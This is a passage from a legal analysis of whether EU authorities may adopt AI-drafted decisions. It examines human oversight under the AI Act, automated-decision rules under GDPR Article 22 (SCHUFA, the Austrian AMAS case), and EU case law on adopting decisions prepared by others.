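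One could infer that administrative authorities are free to let AI do more. The legislature had a good opportunity to write a similar sentence about them in Recital 60, which deals with asylum and visa cases, where mistakes can be disastrous for the applicant. But that recital requires the AI tools to be accurate, non-discriminatory and transparent without saying who must drive the decision. Recital 58, on public benefits, also warns against hampering innovative approaches in public administration. A plausible reason for the difference is that judges are independent and often have the last word, whereas people can usually challenge an authority's decision in court.

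This inference is weaker for a market surveillance authority or a competition authority. Their drafting tools aren't in Annex III, so we wouldn't expect the recitals that explain the annex to cover them. The legislature may have chosen to say nothing about benefits and asylum, but it may never have considered orders to correct software.

One could also infer the opposite, that the principle extends to all public decisions. Recital 61 classifies court tools as high-risk because of possible bias, error and opacity. An authority that establishes facts and applies the law to them runs the same risks. It often does so years before a judge looks at the case, and many people never appeal.

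But a recital can't create a duty, and recital 61 also mentions the right to a fair trial and judicial independence, which most administrative authorities don't have. Extending the recital to regulators also wouldn't exclude a complete AI draft, because it doesn't exclude one even for courts, where it clearly applies. The Commission gives a system that drafts entire judgments as an example of a high-risk tool for courts, which means that courts may use it if they meet the requirements. Applied to a regulator, recital 61 would require that a human make the *final* decision, which is already the premise of this report's question.

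### What the Act leaves open

The Act is ambiguous about how the system's output may become the authority's decision. It regulates how the provider builds the system and gives the person affected a right to information about the result. It also requires competent overseers, but it doesn't specify how much of the decision may come from the output, or how much of the output an official has to check before signing. It doesn't require a human to find the facts, choose the measure or write the reasons.

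The Act also doesn't say what happens to a decision if somebody breaches Article 14. Suppose the provider of the benefits system built an interface that hides contradictory evidence, and the office sent out the tenant's order. The market surveillance authority could fine the provider. It could also fine the office for a breach of Article 26, if national law allows fines against public bodies. But no provision of the Act makes the order void, requires a court to annul it, or protects it from annulment.

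The office could argue that Article 14 places a duty on the software's provider, who took no part in the decision. The tenant could answer that the article exists to protect the fundamental rights of people like her. A court would have to settle this under the general law on administrative decisions, and it would probably ask whether the hidden evidence could have changed the result.

If she claims instead that the official relied too much on the draft, she will struggle to prove it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that automation bias is rarely evident from a single decision, and that re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They think expert testimony about the working conditions is the most practical evidence. If the logs showed that the official approved 40 drafts in four hours, or one every six minutes, an expert could usefully comment on that pace. But it would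 remain unclear what order a proper review would have produced, since the outcome of a legal procedure can be tested only through another such procedure.

Other law still applies alongside the Act (recital 63), so an office could fulfil every duty in Articles 14, 26 and 27 and still lose in court.

### Three readings

On a *permissive* reading, AI may prepare any or all of a decision as long as the oversight is effective. Several provisions support this reading. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that generate "decisions", as well as predictions and recommendations. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to grant or revoke benefits, which the Act regulates but does not ban. The explicit limits in biometric cases also suggest that the legislature would have written a general limit if it had wanted one.

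The main weakness of the permissive reading is that it depends on effective human oversight. If an official can't check a long draft in the time she has, her oversight isn't effective, so the amount of preparation matters after all. The absence of a ban also doesn't amount to authorisation.

The permissive reading is a reconstruction from the Act's text. Micklitz and Sartor come fairly close to it, though they don't say that AI may write the whole decision. They observe that the Act regulates AI but doesn't discuss using it for enforcement, and they want authorities to use AI in preparing regulatory action. For example, they propose using it to compare a provider's documentation with the legal requirements and determine whether the provider has met them. In the recruitment case, that would be the step of applying the law. But they consider careful human control of the output indispensable,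 because language models gave only tentative answers at the time of writing in 2024. They also warn that checking documents isn't enough, since somebody has to verify that the documents are true.

A *restrictive* reading would allow AI only to assist an official who works out the decision herself. Its supporters could cite recital 61, which contrasts supporting judges with replacing them, and Article 14(4)(b), which mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". They could also cite the exemptions in Article 6(3), which treat AI as harmless only when it takes no part in the assessment itself.

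The restrictive approach is the weakest of the three as an interpretation of the Act. A complete draft can be a recommendation for a decision that a natural person takes. A system that fails the conditions in Article 6(3) becomes high-risk, but the authority may still use it under stricter rules. The European Ombudsman's office follows something like the restrictive approach in its own work, but as internal policy rather than as an interpretation of the Act. The restrictive reading of the Act is also a reconstruction.

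On a *functional* reading, the decision is made by whoever exercises the judgement. In the recruitment case, someone must judge whether three months is a fair deadline and whether a correction is enough. If the official considers these questions and could have answered them differently, the decision is hers even though AI wrote every sentence. If she only accepts the draft's answers, the system has in effect decided.

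The reference to automation bias supports this reading, because a legislature that cared only about a human signature would have had no reason to worry about people relying too much on a machine. Article 14(3) also makes oversight depend on the system's autonomy and context of use, so a system that proposes a whole order needs more oversight than one that finds documents. But the Act never makes the exercise of judgement a legal test, and most of Article 14 is about what the overseer *can* do.

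Laux and Ruschemeier provide the most support for the functional reading, although they don't present it as a general theory of the Act. They worry about decisions that a human formally makes but a machine directs, and they argue that complying with the Act's Articles 14 and 26 doesn't prevent a decision from counting as automated under the GDPR. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* takes a related view, treating overseers as part of a compound decision-making process. It builds on a framework by Lazcoz and De Hert, who argue that organisations must govern human intervention as part of their wider governance.

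The permissive and functional readings give the same answer in most cases. They differ when a well-trained official with a good interface and plenty of time signs without reading. Under the permissive reading, the ability to oversee is enough, so the provider and the office have probably done what the Act requires, but under the functional reading no human made the decision. The functional reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better, but its defenders have to explain how anyone else could tell what the official considered.

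### The draft standard and how to test oversight

Technical standards could supply part of the answer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system built to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

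The standard on human oversight is late. In December 2025, the Spanish AI agency's guide to Article 14, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), still referred to a single planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May 2026 human oversight had become a separate Part 3, and the original document covered only logging. The German standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

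CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets the European standards bodies skip the final vote on urgent AI standards after a positive consultation and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, objections to the draft may not change the first edition.

Judging by its table of contents, DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on overloaded overseers, on how to disregard, override or reverse an output, on awareness of automation bias, and on testing for that bias, which goes beyond a warning in the manual. The two clauses on automation bias fit on a single page, while the material on reviewers of biometric matches takes up about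 two pages.

According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. The benefits office is therefore unlikely to find guidance in it on how many repayment orders one official can properly review in a day.

Langer and colleagues discuss how an auditor could check compliance with Article 14. A checklist would take few resources. The auditor would confirm that somebody has told the official about her tendency to over-trust AI, that she has had training and that the system has a stop button. The benefits office could pass this check even if nobody there had ever caught a mistake. The auditor could instead observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct faulty outputs, which would take more resources.

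Their position paper contains no such experiment. They suggest combining the two by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. It is still unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff, and whether results from one context hold in another. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

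The authority in the recruitment case could run such a test on its own officials, though the Act doesn't require it. It would insert a few false statements into draft orders and count how many the officials miss.

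## When does the law treat the preparation as the decision?

Under EU data protection law, an automated output can itself count as the decision even if a human takes the final step, depending on how closely that step follows the output. This rule protects only natural persons. An AI-drafted order against the tenant or the single programmer may therefore be unlawful even if an official signs it, but a company can't challenge the same order on this ground.

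### Article 22 and its counterpart for EU institutions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

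The prohibition has three exceptions. A decision may be solely automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. In practice, a public authority can rely only on the third. For example, a benefits office that orders a tenant to repay €4,000 isn't performing a contract, and the tenant is unlikely to consent.

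According to the CJEU, such a law must at least let the person demand human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the decision. It must also oblige the authority to use sound statistical methods and to guard against errors and discrimination. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the authority also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

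EU institutions have their own data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, which the EDPS enforces. Its Article 24 repeats Article 22 of the GDPR almost word for word, except that only EU law can authorise an institution's automated decisions. Under a recital, the two regulations should be interpreted uniformly wherever they follow the same principles, so the case law on Article 22 should apply to the Commission and the ECB too.

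### Why a credit score was a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other clients how likely somebody is to repay a loan. It assigns people to groups with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

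A regulator could defend an AI draft in the same way, by saying that the machine prepares the decision and somebody else makes it. The Hessian data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was already an automated decision.

The Court said yes, on the facts the Wiesbaden court had described. It examined three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court found the concept broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated because computing the score was profiling. The effects were significant because an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court therefore treated producing a score that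 plays such a "determining role" as a decision in itself.

The word "solely" therefore matters less than one would expect. The Court treated the score, which was produced without human involvement, as the decision, and didn't ask whether the bank's refusal was solely automated. Having a bank employee look at OQ's application would have made a difference only if the bank then relied less on the score.

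The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection that arises when three parties are involved. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ any information about the logic behind it, because that duty applies to whoever takes the automated decision. The bank might owe her that information but generally wouldn't have it. The safeguards for automated decisions wouldn't cover the score either, although it had largely settled the outcome. The Court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 in this way.

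An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the first argument rests on the factual finding that the bank's refusals were almost automatic. The same score might not be a decision if a lender regularly departed from it.

### An AI draft that officials nearly always adopt

On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared the case to AI systems that do preparatory work, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The comparison fits the tenant's case fairly well. The repayment order has legal effects for her, the system evaluates her economic situation, and no human writes the draft. The remaining question is whether the draft plays a determining role.

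The adoption rate alone can't settle this. Suppose the benefits office's system produces 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong. Careful officials who catch every mistake sign 980 unchanged, and officials who read nothing sign all 1,000. Both groups adopt almost every draft. If that were enough for Article 22 to apply, an authority could make its tool unlawful by making it more accurate, which can't be the point of the rule.

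A better test is whether the official would also have signed the opposite order if the system had drafted it from the same file. If she would have, the draft determined the result. The two groups differ only in the 20 wrong drafts, so somebody has to look at those.

datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 case involving the Austrian credit agency KSV1870. An energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. It held that Article 22 of the GDPR applied to KSV1870 because the supplier had relied on its score as a decisive criterion.

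A draft order cites documents and gives reasons, so an official can check it, whereas a bank can't see what lies behind a credit score. This difference favours the authority, but only if the official actually checks the draft.

The benefits office could also argue that SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, and that there is no gap to close when one body both runs the tool and signs the order. The office has the file, the draft and the logs, and it can't send the tenant to somebody else for an explanation. The argument is reasonable as to the gap, but weaker if the office bought a commercial model and knows little about how it works.

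The programmer's case is less clear than the tenant's because the order is about her software, not about her. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it also covers processing without profiling. However, the CJEU explained the article's purpose by pointing to the risks of evaluating personal aspects, such as someone's reliability or economic situation. A court could decide either way on whether the article covers a draft that evaluates only training data and logs.

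### The Austrian employment service

The argument about separate organisations failed in Austria two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. From 2016, the country's public employment service developed AMAS, a system that calculated the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The inputs included age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and the regional labour market. The system then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. People in the low group could still get most kinds of support, but not expensive specialised training. An adviser was supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker and had the final say.

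In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021, when its use was to become compulsory. The authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but it considered these guidelines non-binding and couldn't rule out that some advisers would rely on the calculation alone. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, holding that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention.

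The data protection authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The court waited for the SCHUFA judgment, then set the lower court's ruling aside. It held that the advisers' final say did not by itself take AMAS outside Article 22, since the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. The separation between a calculation and the decision it shapes may be purely formal. Training and instructions might show that the grouping didn't rest *exclusively* on AMAS, but AMAS could still be *decisive* for it.

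The Verwaltungsgerichtshof left open whether it was decisive and sent the case back, because the lower court hadn't established which other factors the advisers considered and how much weight they gave them.

The court accepted that the employment service had a sufficient legal basis for processing the data, including health data, but saw nothing in the service's governing statute that would authorise an automated decision. A market surveillance authority with broad powers to collect evidence could easily be in the same position. It could be entitled to analyse the programmer's file without any law allowing it to automate the decision in her case.

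In August 2025, the German e-government centre NEGZ asked in its slides *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* whether the two judgments had made Article 22 a "show-stopper" for AI in public administration. On 1 September, Austria's Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes its finding that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". An interview with the job seeker always came before the assessment. Advisers were instructed to consider factors that AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing, and had to depart from its value when they disagreed with it. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections, and the offices tracked changes so that they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the calculation.

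The court refused an ordinary appeal but left the data protection authority the option of an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, an EU agency for research on working conditions, concludes that the ruling supports the continued use of AMAS. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the employment service had to delete all the data, and the project is over.

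This is the latest ruling in the case, and it gives some hope to authorities that want to use AI drafts, but less than it may seem. The planned compulsory use never started, so the court was largely judging rules and safeguards, and it relied on having seen no sign that advisers would ignore them. The advisers also met the person, which gave them information the software lacked. When AI prepares the whole decision, an official may know only what the system has shown her about the case.

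The legal test hasn't become milder. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) repeated that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides a later decision, citing its own 2023 judgment.

### What the authority would have to explain

If the AI draft counts as the decision, the tenant can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. Unlike the right in Article 86 of the AI Act, this right applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

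In 2025, the Court of Justice clarified the standard for explaining automated decisions in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court as requiring a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". An organisation that considers the information a trade secret must still disclose it to the competent court or supervisory authority for assessment, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

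The word "actually" is hard to apply to a language model, because a model that drafted the repayment order has no list of factors and weights like the one a credit agency can provide. If the office asks the model why it counted a gift from the tenant's parents as income, the model generates another text, which may not describe how it produced the first one. The office could still tell the tenant which documents and instructions the system received and which of her data the draft relies on. That might be enough for her to challenge the order, but the judgment was about a credit profile, and its application to drafted decisions is an open question.

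A person also needs to show that the right applies at all. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments in four cases about access to SCHUFA scores and sent the cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Nicolas (2026) writes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it matters whether a company's decision on the contract depended decisively on the score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing these rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. The tenant could have a similar difficulty, because she would need to know how the office uses its drafts before she could demand an explanation of hers.

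### The proposal to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI amendments of July 2026. Article 22 would have listed the cases in which automated decisions are permissible, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

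The proposal would have changed little for regulators, because they depend on authorising laws rather than contracts. Banks and online shops had more to gain.

The member states seem to have dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, revised the Commission's version and also covers Regulation 2018/1725. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the weakening of Article 22 no longer appeared in a draft of the first compromise text. The Council then prepared a second compromise text for a meeting on 24 April. The European Parliament also has to agree, and it could in theory bring the change back. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected negotiations to take two to three years, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest (*Newsletter Nr. 3/2025*, 2025). For now, Article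 22 applies in its original wording.

### Can a company rely on SCHUFA by analogy?

Most decisions in competition law, product safety and banking supervision are about companies, so they fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725.

Some decisions in these fields affect individuals. If the ECB finds a candidate unfit to help run a bank, she may lose the job. Article 24 could therefore apply if an AI output determined that finding. The ECB's Heimdall tool only extracts information, so it probably doesn't determine the finding.

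A company's lawyer could still try to extend the SCHUFA reasoning by analogy. The Court worried that an organisation could escape the rules by calling the decisive step preparatory, and an authority can do this to a company just as easily. A fine of €10 million can also do more damage than a refused phone contract. As under the functional reading of the AI Act, a signature doesn't show that the official exercised judgement.

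The arguments against extending the prohibition itself to companies by analogy are stronger. An analogy normally requires an unintended gap in the law, but the legislature deliberately limited the GDPR to natural persons. The CJEU also justified its broad reading by citing dangers that mostly concern people, such as discrimination because of ethnic origin or health. An extended prohibition would have hardly any usable exceptions, because legislatures have had little reason to authorise automated decisions against companies that Article 22 never prohibited.

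A court could more plausibly borrow the CJEU's method without the prohibition. The CJEU located the decision by looking at what the final act followed in practice, and gave little weight to who formally took it. A court reviewing the order against the company could do the same when it asks whether the competent official exercised any discretion. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) already discuss SCHUFA and the Austrian case as questions of administrative law in *Automated Administrative Decisions*.

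*When is a decision automated?* criticises the legal definitions for leaving out the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. It proposes classifying these systems to identify which fundamental rights are at stake and which sector-specific laws apply. For an order against a company, the next law to check is the one governing how authorities must reach their decisions.

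## May an authority adopt a decision it did not prepare itself?

An authority may adopt a decision that somebody else prepared. Ministers, commissioners and boards do this routinely, and the EU courts don't object to the practice itself. But they have struck down decisions because nobody could prove which text the responsible body had adopted, because the experts behind a decision lacked the right knowledge, or because one of those experts had a conflict of interest. None of these cases was about AI, but they are the closest precedents, and both companies and individuals can rely on them.

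### Reasons and careful examination

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person, including companies, the right to have the EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. This right to good administration includes the right to be heard before any individual measure that would adversely affect them, the right to see their own file, and the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) also requires legal acts to state their reasons.

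Article 41 by its wording binds only EU bodies, but national authorities must meet much the same standard when they apply EU law, because the CJEU treats good administration as a general principle. The order in the recruitment case must also state its "exact grounds" under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which Article 79 of the AI Act makes applicable. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before issuing the order. Both requirements apply whether or not the authority's drafting tool is high-risk.

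The duty to examine a case carefully and impartially comes mainly from case law. In 1991, the Court of Justice decided a dispute about an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported from Japan. The Commission had refused to exempt the microscope from customs duty because a group of experts thought that a European device was equivalent. The Court held that an authority with wide discretion must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the individual case.

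The Commission had followed the group's opinion in every case because it had no other source of information. The Court didn't forbid this, but concluded that the experts therefore had to have the necessary technical knowledge. It found no sign that they did and declared the decision invalid. This suggests that the less an official can judge independently, the better an AI tool that prepares decisions has to be. If an authority's staff always follow the draft because they can't assess training data themselves, the authority would need good evidence that the tool can.

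### Adopting the reasons as well as the result

The leading judgment on drafts is the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994), usually called the PVC case. In December 1988, the European Commission found that a group of chemical companies had met regularly to set target prices and quotas for the plastic PVC, and fined them. The companies became suspicious of the document they received because it had taken a long time to arrive and its typography suggested that somebody had added or corrected important passages.

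The lower court ordered the Commission to produce its minutes and the original decision, but the Commission couldn't produce an authenticated original. At their meeting, the commissioners had drafts in English, French and German, and they left the Dutch and Italian versions to the competition commissioner. Someone who wasn't a commissioner added a paragraph to the reasons after the meeting.

The European Commission defended itself by dividing a decision into an intellectual component, in which the commissioners agree on what to do, and a formal one, which only carries out that agreement and includes drafting and translating the text. The Court of Justice rejected the division. Nobody can understand the result of such a decision without its reasons, so the commissioners have to adopt both, and afterwards their staff may correct only spelling and grammar. The Court annulled the decision because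 the Commission hadn't authenticated it with the required signatures, which would have established the final text.

The Court objected to text that had never been before the commissioners. It also said that the commissioners can't just state their intention without becoming "involved in the drafting and finalization", but this isn't a ban on AI drafting. The drafts they were considering were already a week old, and the Court didn't ask who had written them.

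A complete AI draft that an official reads, corrects and then adopts can meet this requirement. It is harder to defend having the official decide the result first and the software then write the reasons, even though the human seems more involved. If nobody adopts those reasons afterwards, the authority has repeated the Commission's mistake. It also repeats that mistake if it machine-translates the decision after the meeting and nobody adopts the translated version that binds a company.

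The PVC judgment rests on *collegiality*, the principle that the commissioners decide together and share responsibility. That principle doesn't apply to a national authority run by a single director, but the argument that result and reasons belong together should, because it doesn't depend on how many people decide. The Court also accepted that the commissioners may let one commissioner order a company to submit to an investigation, because that is a simple measure of management, but may not let one commissioner find an infringement. Early steps in a case can therefore be delegated more freely than the final order.

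Authentication has become easier since then. In *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that an EU agency had properly authenticated a decision and its annex with the help of a computer program called ARES. A regulator could similarly lock the version of an AI draft that the official approved, and keep the earlier versions to show what she changed.

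### Relying on experts

An authority often can't redo the work of a committee of outside experts, and in this respect the committee is more like an AI tool than the authority's own staff are.

The *Artegodan* case, decided in 2002, concerned a Commission order that member states withdraw their authorisations for appetite suppressants such as amfepramone. The Commission had cited the opinions of a scientific committee on medicines. In its judgment, reproduced on BAILII, the court accepted that the Commission can't do such scientific assessments itself. The committee's opinion doesn't bind the Commission, but it is so important to the decision that a legal defect in the opinion makes the decision unlawful too.

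The judges don't redo the science either. They check whether the committee functioned properly, whether its opinion is consistent, and whether there is "a comprehensible link" between the findings and the conclusions. The committee also has to name the main reports it relied on and explain any significant departure from the reports the companies supplied. These would be good minimum requirements for an AI draft. In the recruitment case, the draft would have to identify the logs behind each finding and give reasons for rejecting the company's analysis of how its software treats older applicants.

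The Commission lost because it had no power to adopt the decisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00*. The judges added that the withdrawal would have been unlawful anyway. In 1996, the committee had accepted an average weight loss of 2 to 5 kg after short-term treatment as evidence that the drugs worked. Three years later it reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, because it now asked about long-term effects. A careful official could have noticed this by comparing the two opinions, without knowing any pharmacology. Not every error in specialist work can be caught this way, but the case is a reason not to dismiss reviewers who know less than the system that drafted the text.

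The Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although a scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to people. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban and lost in the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002). The judges held that an institution may reject such advice, but must explain why at a scientific level at least equal to that of the advice. They added that scientists have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility, so their expertise alone can't justify the exercise of public power.

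The last point applies at least as much to software. It would be unwelcome if courts extended the duty to explain a rejection to AI drafts, because an official could then sign a draft without comment but would have to write a scholarly rebuttal to depart from it. There is little reason to extend the duty, since a scientific committee gives an independent expert opinion, whereas a draft from the authority's own software is an internal working document that the official can discard as she could a colleague's.

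The requirement of impartiality also applies to the people who prepare a decision. In *Dr. August Wolff* (2019), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision on hormone creams because the lead assessor on the expert committee worked for the German medicines agency, which was then in court defending its refusal to renew the authorisation of one company's cream. The company only had to show that the procedure didn't exclude legitimate doubts about her impartiality, not that she was actually biased.

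The provider of an AI model can raise similar doubts about neutrality to those raised by a human drafter's employer. Suppose the company in the recruitment case built its ranking tool on a language model from a large AI developer, and the authority drafts its order with a model from the same developer or from a direct competitor. The company, or the competitor's customers, could reasonably doubt that the draft is neutral, and the authority would find it hard to show that the doubt is unfounded. No court seems to have decided such a case. An authority that enforces the AI Act will face this problem more often than most other authorities.

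### Complete drafts in banking supervision

Under EU banking law, one body can fully prepare a decision that another adopts. The regulation that made the ECB a banking supervisor has its Supervisory Board submit complete draft decisions to the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body. A draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days. The Governing Council must give written reasons for an objection, but needs no reasons to let a draft pass.

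This arrangement exists because the Treaty doesn't make the Supervisory Board a decision-making body of the ECB, and the legislature wanted to keep supervision and monetary policy apart. It shows that one body can prepare a complete draft while another is legally responsible for the decision. It doesn't show that silence is enough to adopt a draft elsewhere, because the legislature expressly created this procedure and the Supervisory Board consists of senior supervisors who deliberate and vote. A regulator that treated an AI draft as adopted whenever no official objected could cite neither an express legal procedure nor deliberation by senior supervisors.

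National authorities also prepare some ECB decisions. In 2016, on a proposal from the Bank of Italy, the ECB opposed Silvio Berlusconi's holding in an Italian bank. Berlusconi challenged the proposal in the Italian courts. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that only the EU courts could review the procedure, because the ECB made the final decision and the proposal didn't bind it. When the EU courts review such a decision, they also examine whether defects in the preparation affect it. An official who carefully reviews an AI draft can therefore still issue an unlawful order, for example if the software never showed her an email that clears the company.

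The most recent major ruling on which act counts as the decision is *Commission v SRB*, from June 2024. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. On 7 June 2017 it adopted a plan, called a resolution scheme, for the Spanish bank Banco Popular, and the Commission endorsed the whole scheme the same day. Two foundations sued the SRB, but according to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, they challenged the wrong act. Only the Commission's endorsement gave the scheme binding effect, so the Commission has to defend it in court. The Court of Justice's *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025), about the Croatian subsidiary of the Russian bank Sberbank, confirmed this.

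This is consistent with the *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the Court treated the preparatory score as the decision, because the two cases raised different questions. *SCHUFA* was about which act triggers the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, and *Commission v SRB* was about which act people can challenge. In the recruitment case, the company would challenge the signed order, not the AI draft, and the authority couldn't defend itself by blaming the software.

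The ruling also deals with how much control the adopting body needs. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court had held that an institution may not hand broad discretion to another body, and that keeping only the power to refuse approval doesn't make such a delegation lawful. The Commission had more control than that in 2017. Its representative could attend the SRB's meetings, join the debate and see all the documents. The Commission also had 24 hours to object to the discretionary parts of the scheme. If it objected, the SRB would have had eight hours to change the scheme in line with the Commission's reasons.

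An official who can only accept or reject an AI draft is thus in a weaker position than the Commission was, and one who can rewrite it is in a stronger one. The analogy is limited, because *Meroni* protects the balance of powers between EU institutions and concerns discretion that shapes economic policy, which is much broader than the discretion to choose a three-month deadline. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) can also take some decisions alone. In *ABLV Bank AS, en liquidation v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that the SRB may decide *not* to resolve a failing bank, and, as the SRB stressed afterwards, no other institution has to endorse that decision.

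The Commission endorsed the Banco Popular scheme the day it arrived, but it had been entitled to follow the SRB's work before then. An official who first sees a case when the software produces its draft has had no such chance to prepare, so the endorsement gives only limited support to authorities that want fast reviews.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

All of these preparers were people or groups of people. An official can ask a case handler why she believed the company's logs rather than an email that contradicts them, and the case handler may remember a doubt that she left out of the draft. The case handler also has duties. The EU's Staff Regulations, for example, require officials to be impartial and to report conflicts of interest, and the institution can discipline them or, after serious misconduct, make them pay for the damage.

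Software has no such duties, and nobody can discipline it. An official can question a language model and will often get a faster and more patient answer than from a colleague, but, as in the tenant's case, the answer may not describe how the draft came about. She should treat it as a pointer to documents she can check.

The person who adopts the draft therefore bears all the responsibility. Marchetti notes that human oversight in practice depends on how the law treats the official when harm follows, both if she disregarded the system's output and if she followed it. If disregarding the output is more likely to damage her career, she has a strong incentive to sign the draft.

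Marchetti also raises the more basic objection that the opacity of machine learning makes it impossible to justify decisions as national law and the Court of Justice require. She sees this as one of the main obstacles to using machine learning for public decisions. The objection is strongest for a system that outputs only a score or a verdict. A language model that drafts an order also writes reasons for it in ordinary legal prose, but these may not be the reasons that produced the result.

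Suppose the draft orders the company to correct its software because three weeks of logs are missing. Hostile press coverage of the company in the model's training data might have made the draft harsher than it would have been for a company with the same gap and a better reputation. The stated reason would still be true, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the coverage had affected the decision.

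Defenders of AI drafting can reasonably reply that courts review the reasons an authority adopts, not the drafter's thinking. A judge would ask whether the three weeks are missing and whether the gap justifies the order. Human drafters also form a view first and look for arguments afterwards, and courts do not annul a decision for that alone.

The reply depends on what the official does. In the PVC case, the Court of Justice said the duty to give reasons requires an authority to set out "the reasons which prompted it to adopt a decision". If the official reads the passage about the logs, checks it and signs because it convinces her, the missing weeks are the reason that prompted the authority, whatever went on inside the model. If she signs without reading the passage, the missing weeks did not prompt the decision, and the statement of reasons is untrue even if every fact in it is correct.

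It also works better for facts than for discretion. Several measures may be defensible on the same facts, and the EU courts review an authority's complex assessments only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. If a model tends to propose harsher measures for some companies, each draft could still pass this test, and only the official would be likely to notice the pattern. In *Spain v Council*, a 2006 case about cotton subsidies, the Court of Justice required the EU legislature to show that it had actually exercised its discretion by considering all the relevant factors. It would be odd to expect less from an authority that issues orders against individual companies.

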